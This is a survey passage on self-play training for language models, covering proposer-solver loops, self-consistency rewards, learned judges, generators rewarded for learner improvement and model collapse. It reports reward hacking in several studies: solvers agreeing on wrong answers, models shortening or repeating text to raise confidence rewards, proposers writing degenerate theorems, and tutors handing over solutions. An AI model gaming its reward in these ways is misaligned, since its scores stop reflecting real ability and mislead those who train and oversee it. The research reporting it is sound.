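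The self-consistency reward therefore helps only if the most common answer is usually right. This is more likely when a program has a definite output, since correct attempts all reach the same answer while wrong ones tend to differ. That is probably why the reward worked with the gate on. A program that crashes has no correct output, but the solver can still earn the full reward by always giving the same answer.

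Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap approached its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, meaning that the solver's answers almost always agreed with each other but were almost never correct.

Solvers that received the interpreter's verdict collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output can change from run to run. For example, Python may print the members of a set in a different order each time. A solver cannot learn to predict such an output, so the reward becomes uninformative.

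The artificial language rules this out. It has 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. Without the gate, solvers trained on the interpreter's verdict stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53, while those trained on agreement fell well below it. Training on agreement can therefore cause a collapse even when every accepted task has a definite answer. The evidence that solvers learned anything in this language is weaker. With the gate on, accuracy rose to between 0.60 and 0.63, but each accuracy comes from 150 expressions and has a typical random error of about four percentage points, so the rise may be partly chance.

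In Python, the solver trained on agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the interpreter than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think that access to the truth leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver quickly reaches agreement on these whether or not its answer is right. This explanation fits poorly with the paper's other claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The paradox also may not be general, since in the artificial language the solver ended at 0.38 with the better-informed proposer and at 0.18 with the less-informed one.

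### A gate that leaks

In a further experiment, the gate let each faulty program through with a fixed probability, and neither the proposer's nor the solver's reward used the interpreter. Late accuracy on output prediction was 0.674 when the gate blocked every faulty program, 0.651 when one in five got through, and 0.004 when two in five did.

The first signs of trouble appeared much earlier, at a leak of 5%, when the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44 while test accuracy hardly changed. An average over a broader set of tests showed the problem much later. At a leak of 40%, that average was 0.329, slightly above its value before training, although the model could no longer do the task it was practicing.

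Earlier theory about fixed task sets predicts that training on a noisy check still works as long as the check accepts good answers more often than bad ones. By this theory, the leaking gate should have worked at any leak below 100%. Pu and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to feedback, in which faulty tasks in the training set also change what the proposer writes next.

Another experiment kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. This is odd, because the same leak had done almost no harm when it was present from the start. Results may therefore vary a good deal between runs, which makes the exact point of collapse uncertain.

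Training stalled even with the strict gate. When both rewards used the interpreter, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until step 440 as it practiced on stored tasks, and then stopped improving. In the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were still usable late in training, even with no leak. Admitting faulty programs did not relieve this shortage, because too few tasks were suitably difficult.

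### Prior knowledge and the length of training

He and colleagues give more importance to what the model already knows. Their experiments used fixed sets of problems and no proposer, so the tasks could not get worse over time. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems and rewarded it for giving its own most common answer. At first it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

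Nearly all the training runs using five rewards based on agreement or confidence eventually got worse, even though many settings were tried for each reward. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others averaged a measure of certainty over the answer, and the model could raise that average by repeating itself.

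To test whether a model can correct itself this way, researchers trained it on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more certain of the answer it already had.

In one comparison of seven models, with settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the reward became almost completely inaccurate after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. This supports the view that prior knowledge matters, although the correlation could also reflect other differences between the models.

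The mathematics problems had definite answers, which is what a data gate is meant to ensure, but training on agreement still led to a collapse. The gated runs by Pu and colleagues lasted at most 700 steps with eight solver tasks each, or 5,600 tasks in total. The most stable run by He and colleagues went through its 17,000 problems about four times, or roughly 68,000 in total, before it collapsed. With more training, the gated solvers that relied on agreement might have collapsed too. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so one can't tell from them how long a gate would protect such solvers.

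Training on very small sets of 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. In one experiment with 32 problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong, but the model still improved on other mathematics tests. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes the few answers without changing much else. The result may also help explain how R-Zero's solvers could improve while many of their labels were wrong.

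### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A task can have a definite answer and still be useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. They tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), uses three copies of a model with seven billion weights: a solver, a proposer and a *guide*. The guide judges the proposer's tasks. Unlike a guide policy, it does not help the solver with its proofs.

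1. For each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related but simpler one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new theorem.
4. The solver trains on correct proofs of theorems it proves in at most half its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that multiplies a difficulty score by the guide's score.

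The difficulty score is one minus the solve rate, but it is 0 for theorems that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% in each batch. The guide's score is

max[0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)]

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. For example, a theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy scores 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5, before the system rescales the rewards within the batch.

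The researchers developed this scoring by reading theorems from a long trial run and telling the guide to mark down the flaws they saw. The guide doesn't train during SGS, so it may miss flaws that didn't appear in the trial.

To estimate how far each method could go, they fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (M/C)^B]

Here C is the number of attempts generated, R₀ is the share at the start, M is the midpoint of the curve and B is its steepness. The ceiling A is the share the method would approach with unlimited computation. For SGS it was 67.1%, which the paper gives as 7% above the ceiling for reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data typically moved the ceiling by 1.1 points, so the difference is much larger than the fit's uncertainty.

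Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 targets unproved after four million attempts. SGS proved almost 10% of these, but it made eight million attempts. A second run of reinforcement learning alone would probably also prove some of them, because these targets are simply the ones its first run failed to prove.

After about 200 rounds, SGS had proved more targets than a 671-billion-weight version of the same model proved in four attempts at each. By then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes. The comparison shows how much extra computation can achieve on a fixed list of problems, but gives little evidence about which model would do better on new ones.

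Removing parts of SGS caused different kinds of stall.

Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long theorems whose conclusions join many alternatives with "or". Late in training, more than 80% of the new theorems had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets. The solver had more theorems to train on than before, yet it proved fewer targets. A data gate would not have helped, because Lean had accepted proofs of these theorems. However, the fitted ceiling fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%, a drop not much larger than the uncertainty of the fit. The proposer's theorems deteriorated late in the run, so the difference might grow with longer training.

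Giving the proposer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more. When the proposer had neither the targets nor the guide, SGS did no better than reinforcement learning alone, even though the proposer still produced many theorems of suitable difficulty.

With a frozen proposer, SGS did better than reinforcement learning alone but worse than the version without a guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem this proposer could write, and the proposer produced fewer useful ones.

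The solver can also cause the stall. With CISPO, a training method that compares attempts within a group much as GRPO does, the solver's attempts quickly became less varied (their *entropy* fell), and it tended to prove a theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it could not learn, and SGS levelled off at about the same performance as CISPO without a proposer.

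### Loss of variety

A reward for difficulty does not prevent the proposer from setting nearly the same task repeatedly. R-Zero penalizes similar questions, but it compares only their wording, and only within a batch, so two questions that require the same method can avoid the penalty if they are worded differently.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured variety by meaning instead. A separate network turned about 12,500 existing competition problems into lists of numbers, so that similar problems had similar lists, and an algorithm divided them into 128 groups. Each generated question was then assigned to the nearest group. Mishra's system, Prism, adds a reward for questions in neglected groups.

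| Proposer | Groups with any questions | Share of questions in the ten largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

One of R-Zero's groups contained 951 questions. Nearly all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

Prism multiplies the reward for difficulty by

1 + 5 e^(−n/n̄)

where n is a running count of questions in the same group and n̄ is the average count over all groups. The factor is 6 for a group that the proposer has never used, about 2.8 for one with an average count, and almost exactly 1 for one with ten times the average. A question of unsuitable difficulty still earns nothing. Prism also starts each round's proposer as a copy of the latest solver, whereas R-Zero continues from the previous proposer.

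Prism scored higher than R-Zero on all seven mathematics tests, by an average of 2.6 points, but the gain depends on the settings. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Prism scored 81.0% and R-Zero 79.6%. When Mishra changed the 5 in the formula to 1 or 8, Prism's score fell to 78.3% or 78.8%, below R-Zero's. The typical random error on this test is about 1.8 points, so chance could explain all of these MATH-500 differences. The evidence that Prism increases variety is stronger, but the same network both rewarded and measured that variety, which may exaggerate the effect.

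Material from outside the loop can also keep tasks varied. SPICE bases its questions on retrieved documents, and R-Few shows its proposer a few examples written by people. In Mishra's comparison, both did about as well as R-Zero on average, though their scores came from earlier publications.

### Whether a closed loop can produce anything new

If one model writes the tasks, solves them and grades the answers, everything it trains on comes from its own weights. According to Shannon's information theory, such a loop cannot gain information about the outside world. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the loop can still be useful, because a real learner has limited computation and cannot work out everything its knowledge implies.

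For example, a proposer can multiply 89 by 97 and ask a solver which two primes multiply to 8,633. The question determines the answer, so the answer adds no information in Shannon's sense. But the solver has to search for it, and practicing on such questions may teach it to search better.

Liu and colleagues divide data into a part that a given learner can turn into reusable rules and a part that still looks random to it. They call the first part *epiplexity* and use it to measure learnable information. A list of coin flips has almost none, and neither does a multiplication table the learner already knows. Very large numbers to factor may also look random, because the learner cannot find a pattern within its limits.

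To estimate epiplexity, they train a model on the data and compare its surprise at each word or part of a word before and after:

log₂(1/p_first) − log₂(1/p_final)

If the model's probability for a word rises from 1/8 at first encounter to 1/2 after training, that word contributes 2 bits. A coin flip contributes nothing because its probability stays at 1/2. This measure is close to the learning-progress reward that curious agents use, applied to a whole dataset.

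Their experiments used the three kinds of programming task from Absolute Zero. Induction tasks, in which the solver writes a program to fit examples, contained much more learnable information than the other two. Over repeated rounds of training, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising. That is consistent with a stall, but the experiments were small and the measure is new. A learner can also find plenty of structure in data without getting better at the tasks it needs to perform.

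The paper proposes three remedies. Improvements in the solver should also improve the proposer and verifier. The learner should get more weights or more computing time per task as the tasks become richer. And the system should look for outside information that suits its current weaknesses. Liu and colleagues did not build a system with all three, so the proposal remains untested. SGS kept improving for about 200 rounds with a model of fixed size, which suggests growth is not always necessary. But SGS had a list of outside theorems to aim at and a compiler to check its proofs, so it was not a closed loop in the paper's sense.

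### Tasks without a verifier

No program can decide whether an essay is good or a piece of advice is helpful. For such tasks, a system can use a *judge*, a network trained to score answers. If the judge never changes, the solver may eventually improve until the judge can no longer distinguish the solver's better answers from its worse ones.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver. The proposer gets a higher reward for tasks on which the solver scores low, minus a penalty for repetition, and the solver trains on the tasks where its scores vary most. A judge trained on its own verdicts would reinforce its own biases, so the judge learns instead from two kinds of answer pairs, and the system decides in advance which answer in each pair is better.

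In one kind of loop, the proposer and the solver answer the same question, and the solver's answer is treated as better because only the solver is trained to answer questions. In the other, the proposer splits the question into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer is treated as better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

If the judge gives two answers the scores J₁ and J₂, it treats the probability that the first is better as

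1 / [1 + e^(J₂ − J₁)]

A one-point lead thus means a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the answer labeled as better.

The labels are not always right. Chu and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers in each pair, and they excluded ties. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 88% of pairs at first and in about 66% later, as the questions became harder. It preferred the combined answer in only 21% of pairs in the first round, but in more than half by the fourth round and in 70 to 80% later. Most of the labels for these pairs were therefore probably wrong early in training, but the solver still improved.

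The scores below are for a Qwen3 model with four billion weights. The first column covers mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions, and the second covers open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

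J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. With a fixed judge, J-Zero improved about as fast for three rounds and then leveled off. Training the judge therefore seems to prolong learning, especially on open-ended tasks, but the version with a fixed judge still achieves more than half the gain in both columns.

That judge also supplied a good deal of outside knowledge, which R-Zero did not have. It was a network with eight billion weights, already trained on preference data that people had helped to curate. AlpacaEval, the test with the largest gain, also relies on an automatic evaluator, so part of the improvement may reflect a style that automatic judges score highly.

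A model can sometimes judge its own answers if checking an answer is easier than finding one. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model solved arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, then checked its own solutions without seeing the correct verdicts. Around step 200, its checks became less accurate as the solver began to exploit them, but they later recovered and true performance kept rising. The untuned model learned with only one of the two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both.

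Another approach is to replace a task the system cannot check with similar tasks it can check. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) did this for single programming problems. Given a hard problem, the proposer writes easier ones that teach parts of the solution. One hard problem asked for the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes a given number. The proposer's exercises included counting how many numbers in a list each divisor divides, and finding the largest whole number that divides at least K of them.

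For each exercise, the proposer writes a program that solves it, and running this program produces the correct outputs. A data gate rejects programs that crash, take too long or always give the same output. The solver then trains on the exercises. The proposer's reward is highest for exercises the solver gets right half the time. The system needs a Python interpreter but doesn't need a way to check answers to the original problem.

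Without a verifier, Test-Time Self-Play raised an eight-billion-weight model's share of correct answers by 35 percentage points on problems the model had solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Most of the gain came within the first ten training steps. Choosing the model's most common solution worked slightly better than Test-Time Self-Play when that solution was already correct, but much worse when the correct solution was only the second most common.

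The exercises did not help with problems the model initially solved in at most 10% of its attempts. Yoshiyama and colleagues think such problems need either outside information or a much stronger search. The training also has to start again for every new problem, so it makes sense only when a single answer is worth a separate training run.

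## Generators rewarded for the learner's improvement

A proposer rewarded for medium difficulty can set tasks that teach nothing, because the solve rate is only a proxy for the learner's improvement. Some systems reward that improvement directly. They train the learner on the generated data, test it on a real target and reward the generator for the change in performance. Curious agents also earn a reward for learning progress, but their reward measures how much a predictor improves on whatever the agent happens to observe.

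If λ stands for the generator's weights and θ for the learner's, the aim is to find the λ that maximizes the average of

S(θ′) − S(θ), where θ′ = Train(θ, X)

Here X is the data that the generator produces with weights λ, and S is the score on the real target. The objective is *nested*, because evaluating the generator once requires a whole round of training. One cycle has four steps.

1. The generator produces a set of data X.
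2. In the inner step, a copy of the learner trains on X.
3. The system tests the trained copy on the real target and subtracts the learner's score before training.
4. In the outer step, the generator's weights change so that it produces more data of the kind that led to large gains.

In the simplest case, the learner is a single number that starts at 0 and should be 3, and one training step moves it a fifth of the way towards the example. A generated example x then takes the learner to x/5, which leaves a squared error of (x/5 − 3)². With x = 3, the learner only gets to 0.6, and the error is 5.76. The slope of the error with respect to x is 2(x/5 − 3)/5, which is −0.96 at x = 3, so a larger x would reduce the error. The generator therefore raises x to the best value, 15, which is five times the target and takes the learner to 3 in a single step.

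### Gradients through the learner's training

In *Generative Teaching Networks* (2019), Such, Rawal and colleagues calculated this slope for real neural networks. Their generator turns random numbers and a label, such as the digit 7, into an image. A new learner trains on 32 batches of 128 such images, and the system then measures its error on real images. The system calculates the slope by working backwards from that error, through all 32 training steps, to the generator's weights.

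This takes a lot of memory, because the calculation needs the intermediate results of every training step. Such and colleagues stored only the learner's weights after each step and recomputed the rest. One graphics processor (GPU) could then handle learners with tens of millions of weights over hundreds of steps, using about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. The calculation also diverged when the learner trained for more steps, until the researchers normalized the weights of both networks.

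*Learning to Generate Synthetic Training Data using Gradient Matching and Implicit Differentiation* (Medvedev and D'yakonov, 2022) tests two substitutes for the full calculation. Implicit differentiation assumes that the learner has trained until its error stops falling, so only the end point matters and the earlier steps don't need to be stored. Gradient matching drops the final test and adjusts the generator until its data would change the learner's weights in the same direction as real data would. Because it compares only directions, 3 would match as well as 15 in the example above. On handwritten digits, both substitutes needed less computation than the full calculation, and learners trained on the resulting data did better.

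Such and colleagues found that learners trained for 32 steps on generated data recognized handwritten digits more accurately than learners trained for 32 steps on real images. With enough further steps, training on real images gave better accuracy.

The paper's best-known figure, a ninefold speed-up, is for predicting which of many network designs would classify small color photographs best after long training on real data. The researchers trained each design for 128 steps on generated images and ranked the designs by the result. Among the half that scored best, the correlation between this ranking and the ranking after 100 passes through the real data was 0.56. Three passes through the real data gave a correlation of 0.52 and took about nine times as long. Over all the designs, however, the correlation for generated images was only 0.36.

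This was good enough for a search through 800 random designs. The search took 16 hours on one GPU, half of them spent training the generator, while a search with real data took ten days. After full training on real photographs, the winning designs from the two searches had error rates of 3.84% and 3.88%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The generated digits were often recognizable but did not look real, and the generated photographs were unrecognizable. Training data therefore doesn't have to look real to work, at least over a few steps, and a person can't judge generated data by looking at it. Such and colleagues suggest that one image may combine what a learner would otherwise have to pick up from many. Another possible reason unrealistic data can work, as in the single-number example, is that a learner with few steps gains more from an exaggerated example than from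 an accurate one.

In a small pole-balancing test, one training step on 512 generated examples taught a new learner to keep the pole up almost perfectly. But training the generator took as many simulator steps as training one policy directly, so such a generator saves steps only if many learners use it.

### An explorer rewarded for the learner's gain

Simulators and games usually don't provide gradients, so the outer step has to treat the learner's training as a black box and learn by trial and error. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to exploration in *Learning to Explore with Meta-Policy Gradient*. Their learner was DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as the force on a joint. DDPG normally explores by adding random noise to its own actions, but they used a separate policy to explore instead.

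The explorer acts for about 100 steps, and the learner trains briefly on the resulting experience. The updated learner then acts for about 200 steps. The explorer's reward is the learner's return in this test minus its return before the update, and the explorer learns from this reward with REINFORCE. Both sets of experience go into the replay buffer, from which the learner trains again, so the test steps are also used for training.

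On a task with two linked pendulums, the learner scored 7,718 on average, against 2,795 with ordinary noise. It matched ordinary DDPG's best result after about 250,000 steps instead of 1.5 million. It also scored higher on four of the other five tasks, though with only three runs per task, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. On the remaining task, in which an arm reaches for a target, its score was no different.

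Xu and colleagues also tried an explorer that could only adjust the amount of noise. It did worse than the independent explorer, which spent much of its time in states the learner rarely visited. The explorer's reward depended only on whether its data helped the learner. A reward for medium difficulty or surprise would not necessarily have led it to those states.

*Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) generalizes the idea to a generator that observes the learner's progress and chooses the learner's next task, or even the size of its training steps. The images of Such and colleagues, by contrast, came in a fixed order regardless of the learner's progress.

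### Stepping stones to unsolved problems

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026), Sundaram, Quan and colleagues applied the nested objective to mathematics problems that a language model with three billion weights had failed in all 128 attempts. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of the model, a generator and a learner. The generator writes problems and answers, and no verifier checks either. It never sees the hard problems and learns about them only through its reward.

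In each cycle, the generator writes four sets of 64 problems. Four copies of the learner train on each set for ten steps and then attempt 64 of the hard problems. The reward for a set is the gain in accuracy averaged across its four copies. When the recent average reward exceeds one percentage point, the system keeps one of the improved copies as the new learner and saves the problems that copy trained on.

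Each generator update requires 16 training runs, or 160 training steps in total. A full run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 GPUs. The reward is also a crude signal. All 64 problems receive the same credit even if one of them produced the whole gain, and it takes many cycles to tell them apart. One more correct answer by one copy raises the reward by 1/256, or about 0.4 percentage points, so a few lucky answers can be mistaken for good teaching.

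To test the saved problems, the researchers trained new learners on them and on half of the hard problems, then tested the learners on the other half. The table shows how many test problems the learners solved at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| With problems from a generator rewarded by solve rate | 14.1% | 9.6% |
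| With SOAR's problems | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| With 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| With 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The generated problems clearly helped. The advantage of rewarding improvement over rewarding a suitable solve rate is less certain on MATH, where results varied by five to eight points between runs. Part of that variation arose because one of the three generators trained with the solve-rate reward led to almost no progress. Success rates are also still low. A single attempt at a MATH problem succeeded 1.7% of the time with SOAR's problems and 0.5% without them.

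Making four times as many attempts at each hard problem raised direct training's MATH score only from 9.6% to 12.4%. This does not fully rule out that SOAR merely benefits from more computation, because a SOAR run used 16 to 20 times as many GPU hours as a direct training run. Some of that computation can serve more than one benchmark, since problems developed for MATH and HARP also helped on a third collection, OlympiadBench.

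Only about a third of the saved problems had a fully correct answer, according to another language model, and 63% were well posed. One asked for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) without saying what f(x) equals, and gave the answer as 2. The generator rewarded by solve rate gave correct answers more often, 55% of the time, but its questions were much less varied. By one measure, 128 of them contained the equivalent of 11 distinct questions, compared with 32 for SOAR's generator on MATH and 35 for the untrained model. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that coherent and varied questions matter more than correct answers for a learner that is stuck. That may not hold for a learner that already solves many of its problems, because training on wrong answers could make it less accurate.

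SOAR's generator did not get better at solving the hard problems itself. Conversely, Ma and colleagues had found that training a guide to solve problems hardly improved its guidance. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes the same mismatch in common practice, where developers train a model to find correct answers and then use its explanations to train other models.

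### A cheaper estimate of the gain

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, avoid the inner training runs by estimating how much a question would teach. Their setting is on-policy distillation, in which a guide scores every token of the learner's answer. The generator writes only questions, because the guide's scores replace the correct answers. For each token position, the system calculates

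s = min(δ/δ_ref, 1) × ω

Here δ measures how much the guide's and the learner's predictions for the next token differ, and δ_ref is a fixed scale. The second factor, ω, is the total probability that the guide gives to the learner's most likely tokens. Suppose δ is large enough for the first factor to be 1. If the guide puts 95% of its probability on those tokens, s is 0.95. If it puts 95% on a token outside that set, s is at most 0.05, since the distillation method adjusts only the learner's most likely tokens and could not teach that one.

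The generator's reward is the sum of the score s over the learner's answer, minus deductions for long answers and for questions that resemble others in the batch. In one example, the learner had to arrange letters, two of which had to stay together. The score was high where the learner counted three items to arrange instead of four.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for three learners, each with its own guide. The distillation method was the same throughout, and only the questions differed.

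| Source of the questions | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 25.7 | 38.8 | 58.1 |
| Untrained generator | 41.1 | 48.2 | 60.8 |
| R-Zero's method | 42.3 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Existing question collection | 43.0 | 50.5 | 62.9 |
| Trained generator | 46.2 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| The guide's own score | 48.4 | 51.7 | 66.0 |

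For the two smaller learners, most of the gain comes from distillation itself, which works fairly well even with questions from an untrained generator. Training the generator adds another 3.4 to 5.1 points, which is more than half of the total gain for the largest learner.

In these runs the generator started as a copy of the learner. Sun and colleagues also tried starting it from the guide, which is the stronger model, and compared the two versions on three programming tests. Without training, the guide's questions gave better results on two of the tests, but neither untrained generator matched the trained learner-based one. Training improved both, and afterwards neither was consistently ahead. Fitting the questions to the guide and learner mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them, as with SPADE's environments.

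The reward is an estimate, so the researchers checked it against actual learning. They took 1,500 existing questions, trained the learner for one step on each, and measured how much closer it came to the guide on other questions. The rank correlation between the reward and this gain was 0.75, or 0.40 after allowing for answer length, difficulty and the learner's uncertainty. None of these questions came from a generator trained to maximize the reward, so the check is weak evidence that such a generator would avoid questions that earn a high reward but teach nothing. The learners' results in the table are better evidence of this.

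Repeating the whole procedure with the improved learner improved it only slightly more. The first round raised the learner's average score on three programming tests from 29.0 to 40.5, and two further rounds raised it only to 41.0.

### Giving the answer away

A generator rewarded for measured gains may raise the measurement without teaching anything. SOAR's generator cannot simply supply the answers to the test, because it is not given the hard problems, but a tutor that discusses a particular problem with the learner can give away the answer. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), Macina, Kapur and Sachan trained language models as mathematics tutors and examined when a reward for learning favors teaching over giving the answer.

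The learner was a language model with eight billion weights that never changed. It "learned" only in the sense that the conversation was in its input when it took the test. If p₀ is its success rate before the conversation and p₁ the rate afterwards, the gain is

(p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

when p₁ is higher, and simply p₁ − p₀ when it is not. A rise from 40% to 55% counts as 0.25, because the learner has gained a quarter of what it could.

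An earlier system tested the learner on the same problem with the whole conversation visible, so the tutor earned the highest reward by stating the solution. Macina and colleagues set three conditions.

- **Transfer.** The test uses a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story.
- **Masking.** The system hides the tutor's words during the test, so the learner can use only what it wrote itself.
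- **A cost for telling.** Another language model reads the conversation, and the tutor receives a penalty if it said anything false or handed over the solution.

They then removed one condition at a time while training a tutor with four billion weights. The last column shows how often an automatic scorer rated the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's.

| Training | Gain on a new problem | Solution handed over | Preferred to human teacher |
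|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No cost for telling | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| No transfer | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| No masking | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The figure of 13% is unreliable because 40% of the conversations in that version broke off early.

The learner improved by almost the same amount in every version, although the tutors behaved very differently. Transfer and masking removed the advantage of telling the learner the method but didn't penalize it, because a learner that copies the method into its own turns can reuse it on the new problem about as well as one that worked it out. Only the explicit penalty distinguished telling from letting the learner work the method out, and even then the tutor gave away the solution in nearly a third of conversations. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

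The reward's omissions also shaped the tutors. In a larger tutor, with 27 billion weights, requests for the learner to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of moves, explanations fell from 19% to 4%, and requests to work independently disappeared. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but each conversation covered only one. SOAR has a similar limitation, since it tests the learner after ten steps and cannot reward a problem that becomes useful only later.

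### Data fitted to one learner

A generator can also produce data that works only for the learner it trained with. In the single-number example, the best example was 15 because the learner moved a fifth of the way toward it in one step. A learner that moves two fifths of the way would land on 6, as far from 3 as it was at the start. A correct example of 3 would have brought it closer.

Medvedev and D'yakonov report that when earlier studies optimized the learner's step size together with the data, the data suited one network design and worked less well for others. Such and colleagues also optimized the step size, but their learner had a new random design and new starting weights in every cycle. Their images then also worked for designs much more complex than any the generator had trained with.

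The language-model studies vary the learner less. Sundaram and colleagues used only copies of a single model, so their results do not show that SOAR's problems would help a different one. Ask to Distill deliberately fits its questions to one learner and one guide, and a new pair may need a new generator. Macina and colleagues did test their 27-billion-weight tutor with another simulated learner. The tutor scored 0.96 out of 1 for giving suitable support, up from 0.60 before training. But a language model assigned that score by judging the tutor's moves, and the score does not measure whether the new learner, or a human one, learned more.

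## What repeated training on generated data does to a model

Rewarding a generator for the learner's improvement gives it a real target, but a learner can also train by imitation alone, without a reward or target. One model produces samples, a second learns to produce similar ones, and a third learns from the second. Such a chain can lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call *model collapse*. Sampling alone can cause this loss, without the faulty tasks and rewards that can make task-setting loops collapse.

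### A shrinking bell curve

Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model consists of only two numbers, a mean and a variance.

1. Draw 100 samples from the real distribution.
2. Fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make these samples most probable.
3. Draw 100 new samples from the fitted model, discard the old ones and return to step 2.

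Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too low. The next round starts from this smaller variance and shrinks it again. After t rounds the expected variance is 0.99ᵗ times the original, or 37% after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000.

The variance of a typical chain shrinks faster than the average, because a few chains with large variances pull the average up. After 100 rounds, the median variance is about 13% of its starting value. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 in the variance formula keeps the expected variance at 1, but the median still falls to about 36%. This happens because random rises and falls don't cancel when they multiply. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value.

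*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance in this corrected version goes to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single chain matters more than the average, because nobody can afford to train a chain of large language models many times.

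Values far from the mean become rare first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original level and the mean stays the same, the share of values more than three original standard deviations away falls from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million, while the share within one rises from 68% to 90%.

The same happens with separate outcomes, such as words. A word with a probability of 0.1% is missing from 90% of samples of 100 words, while a word with a probability of 50% is almost never missing. A model that copies the frequencies in a sample without the rarer word gives that word a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can generate it.

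Larger samples protect common outcomes much better than rare ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the number of rounds until only one outcome is left grows in proportion to the sample size, reaching trillions at the scale of the web. But an outcome that appears once per sample on average is missing from 37% of samples, however large they are.

### Chains of language models

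Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Training on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

The model then continued each block of 64 tokens with 64 of its own, producing a new dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. Perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The generated text shifted towards text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, but it also began to include sentences that the first model would never have produced.

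When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly. They also trained these models for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. In both versions, the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, and this method by itself favors common phrases.

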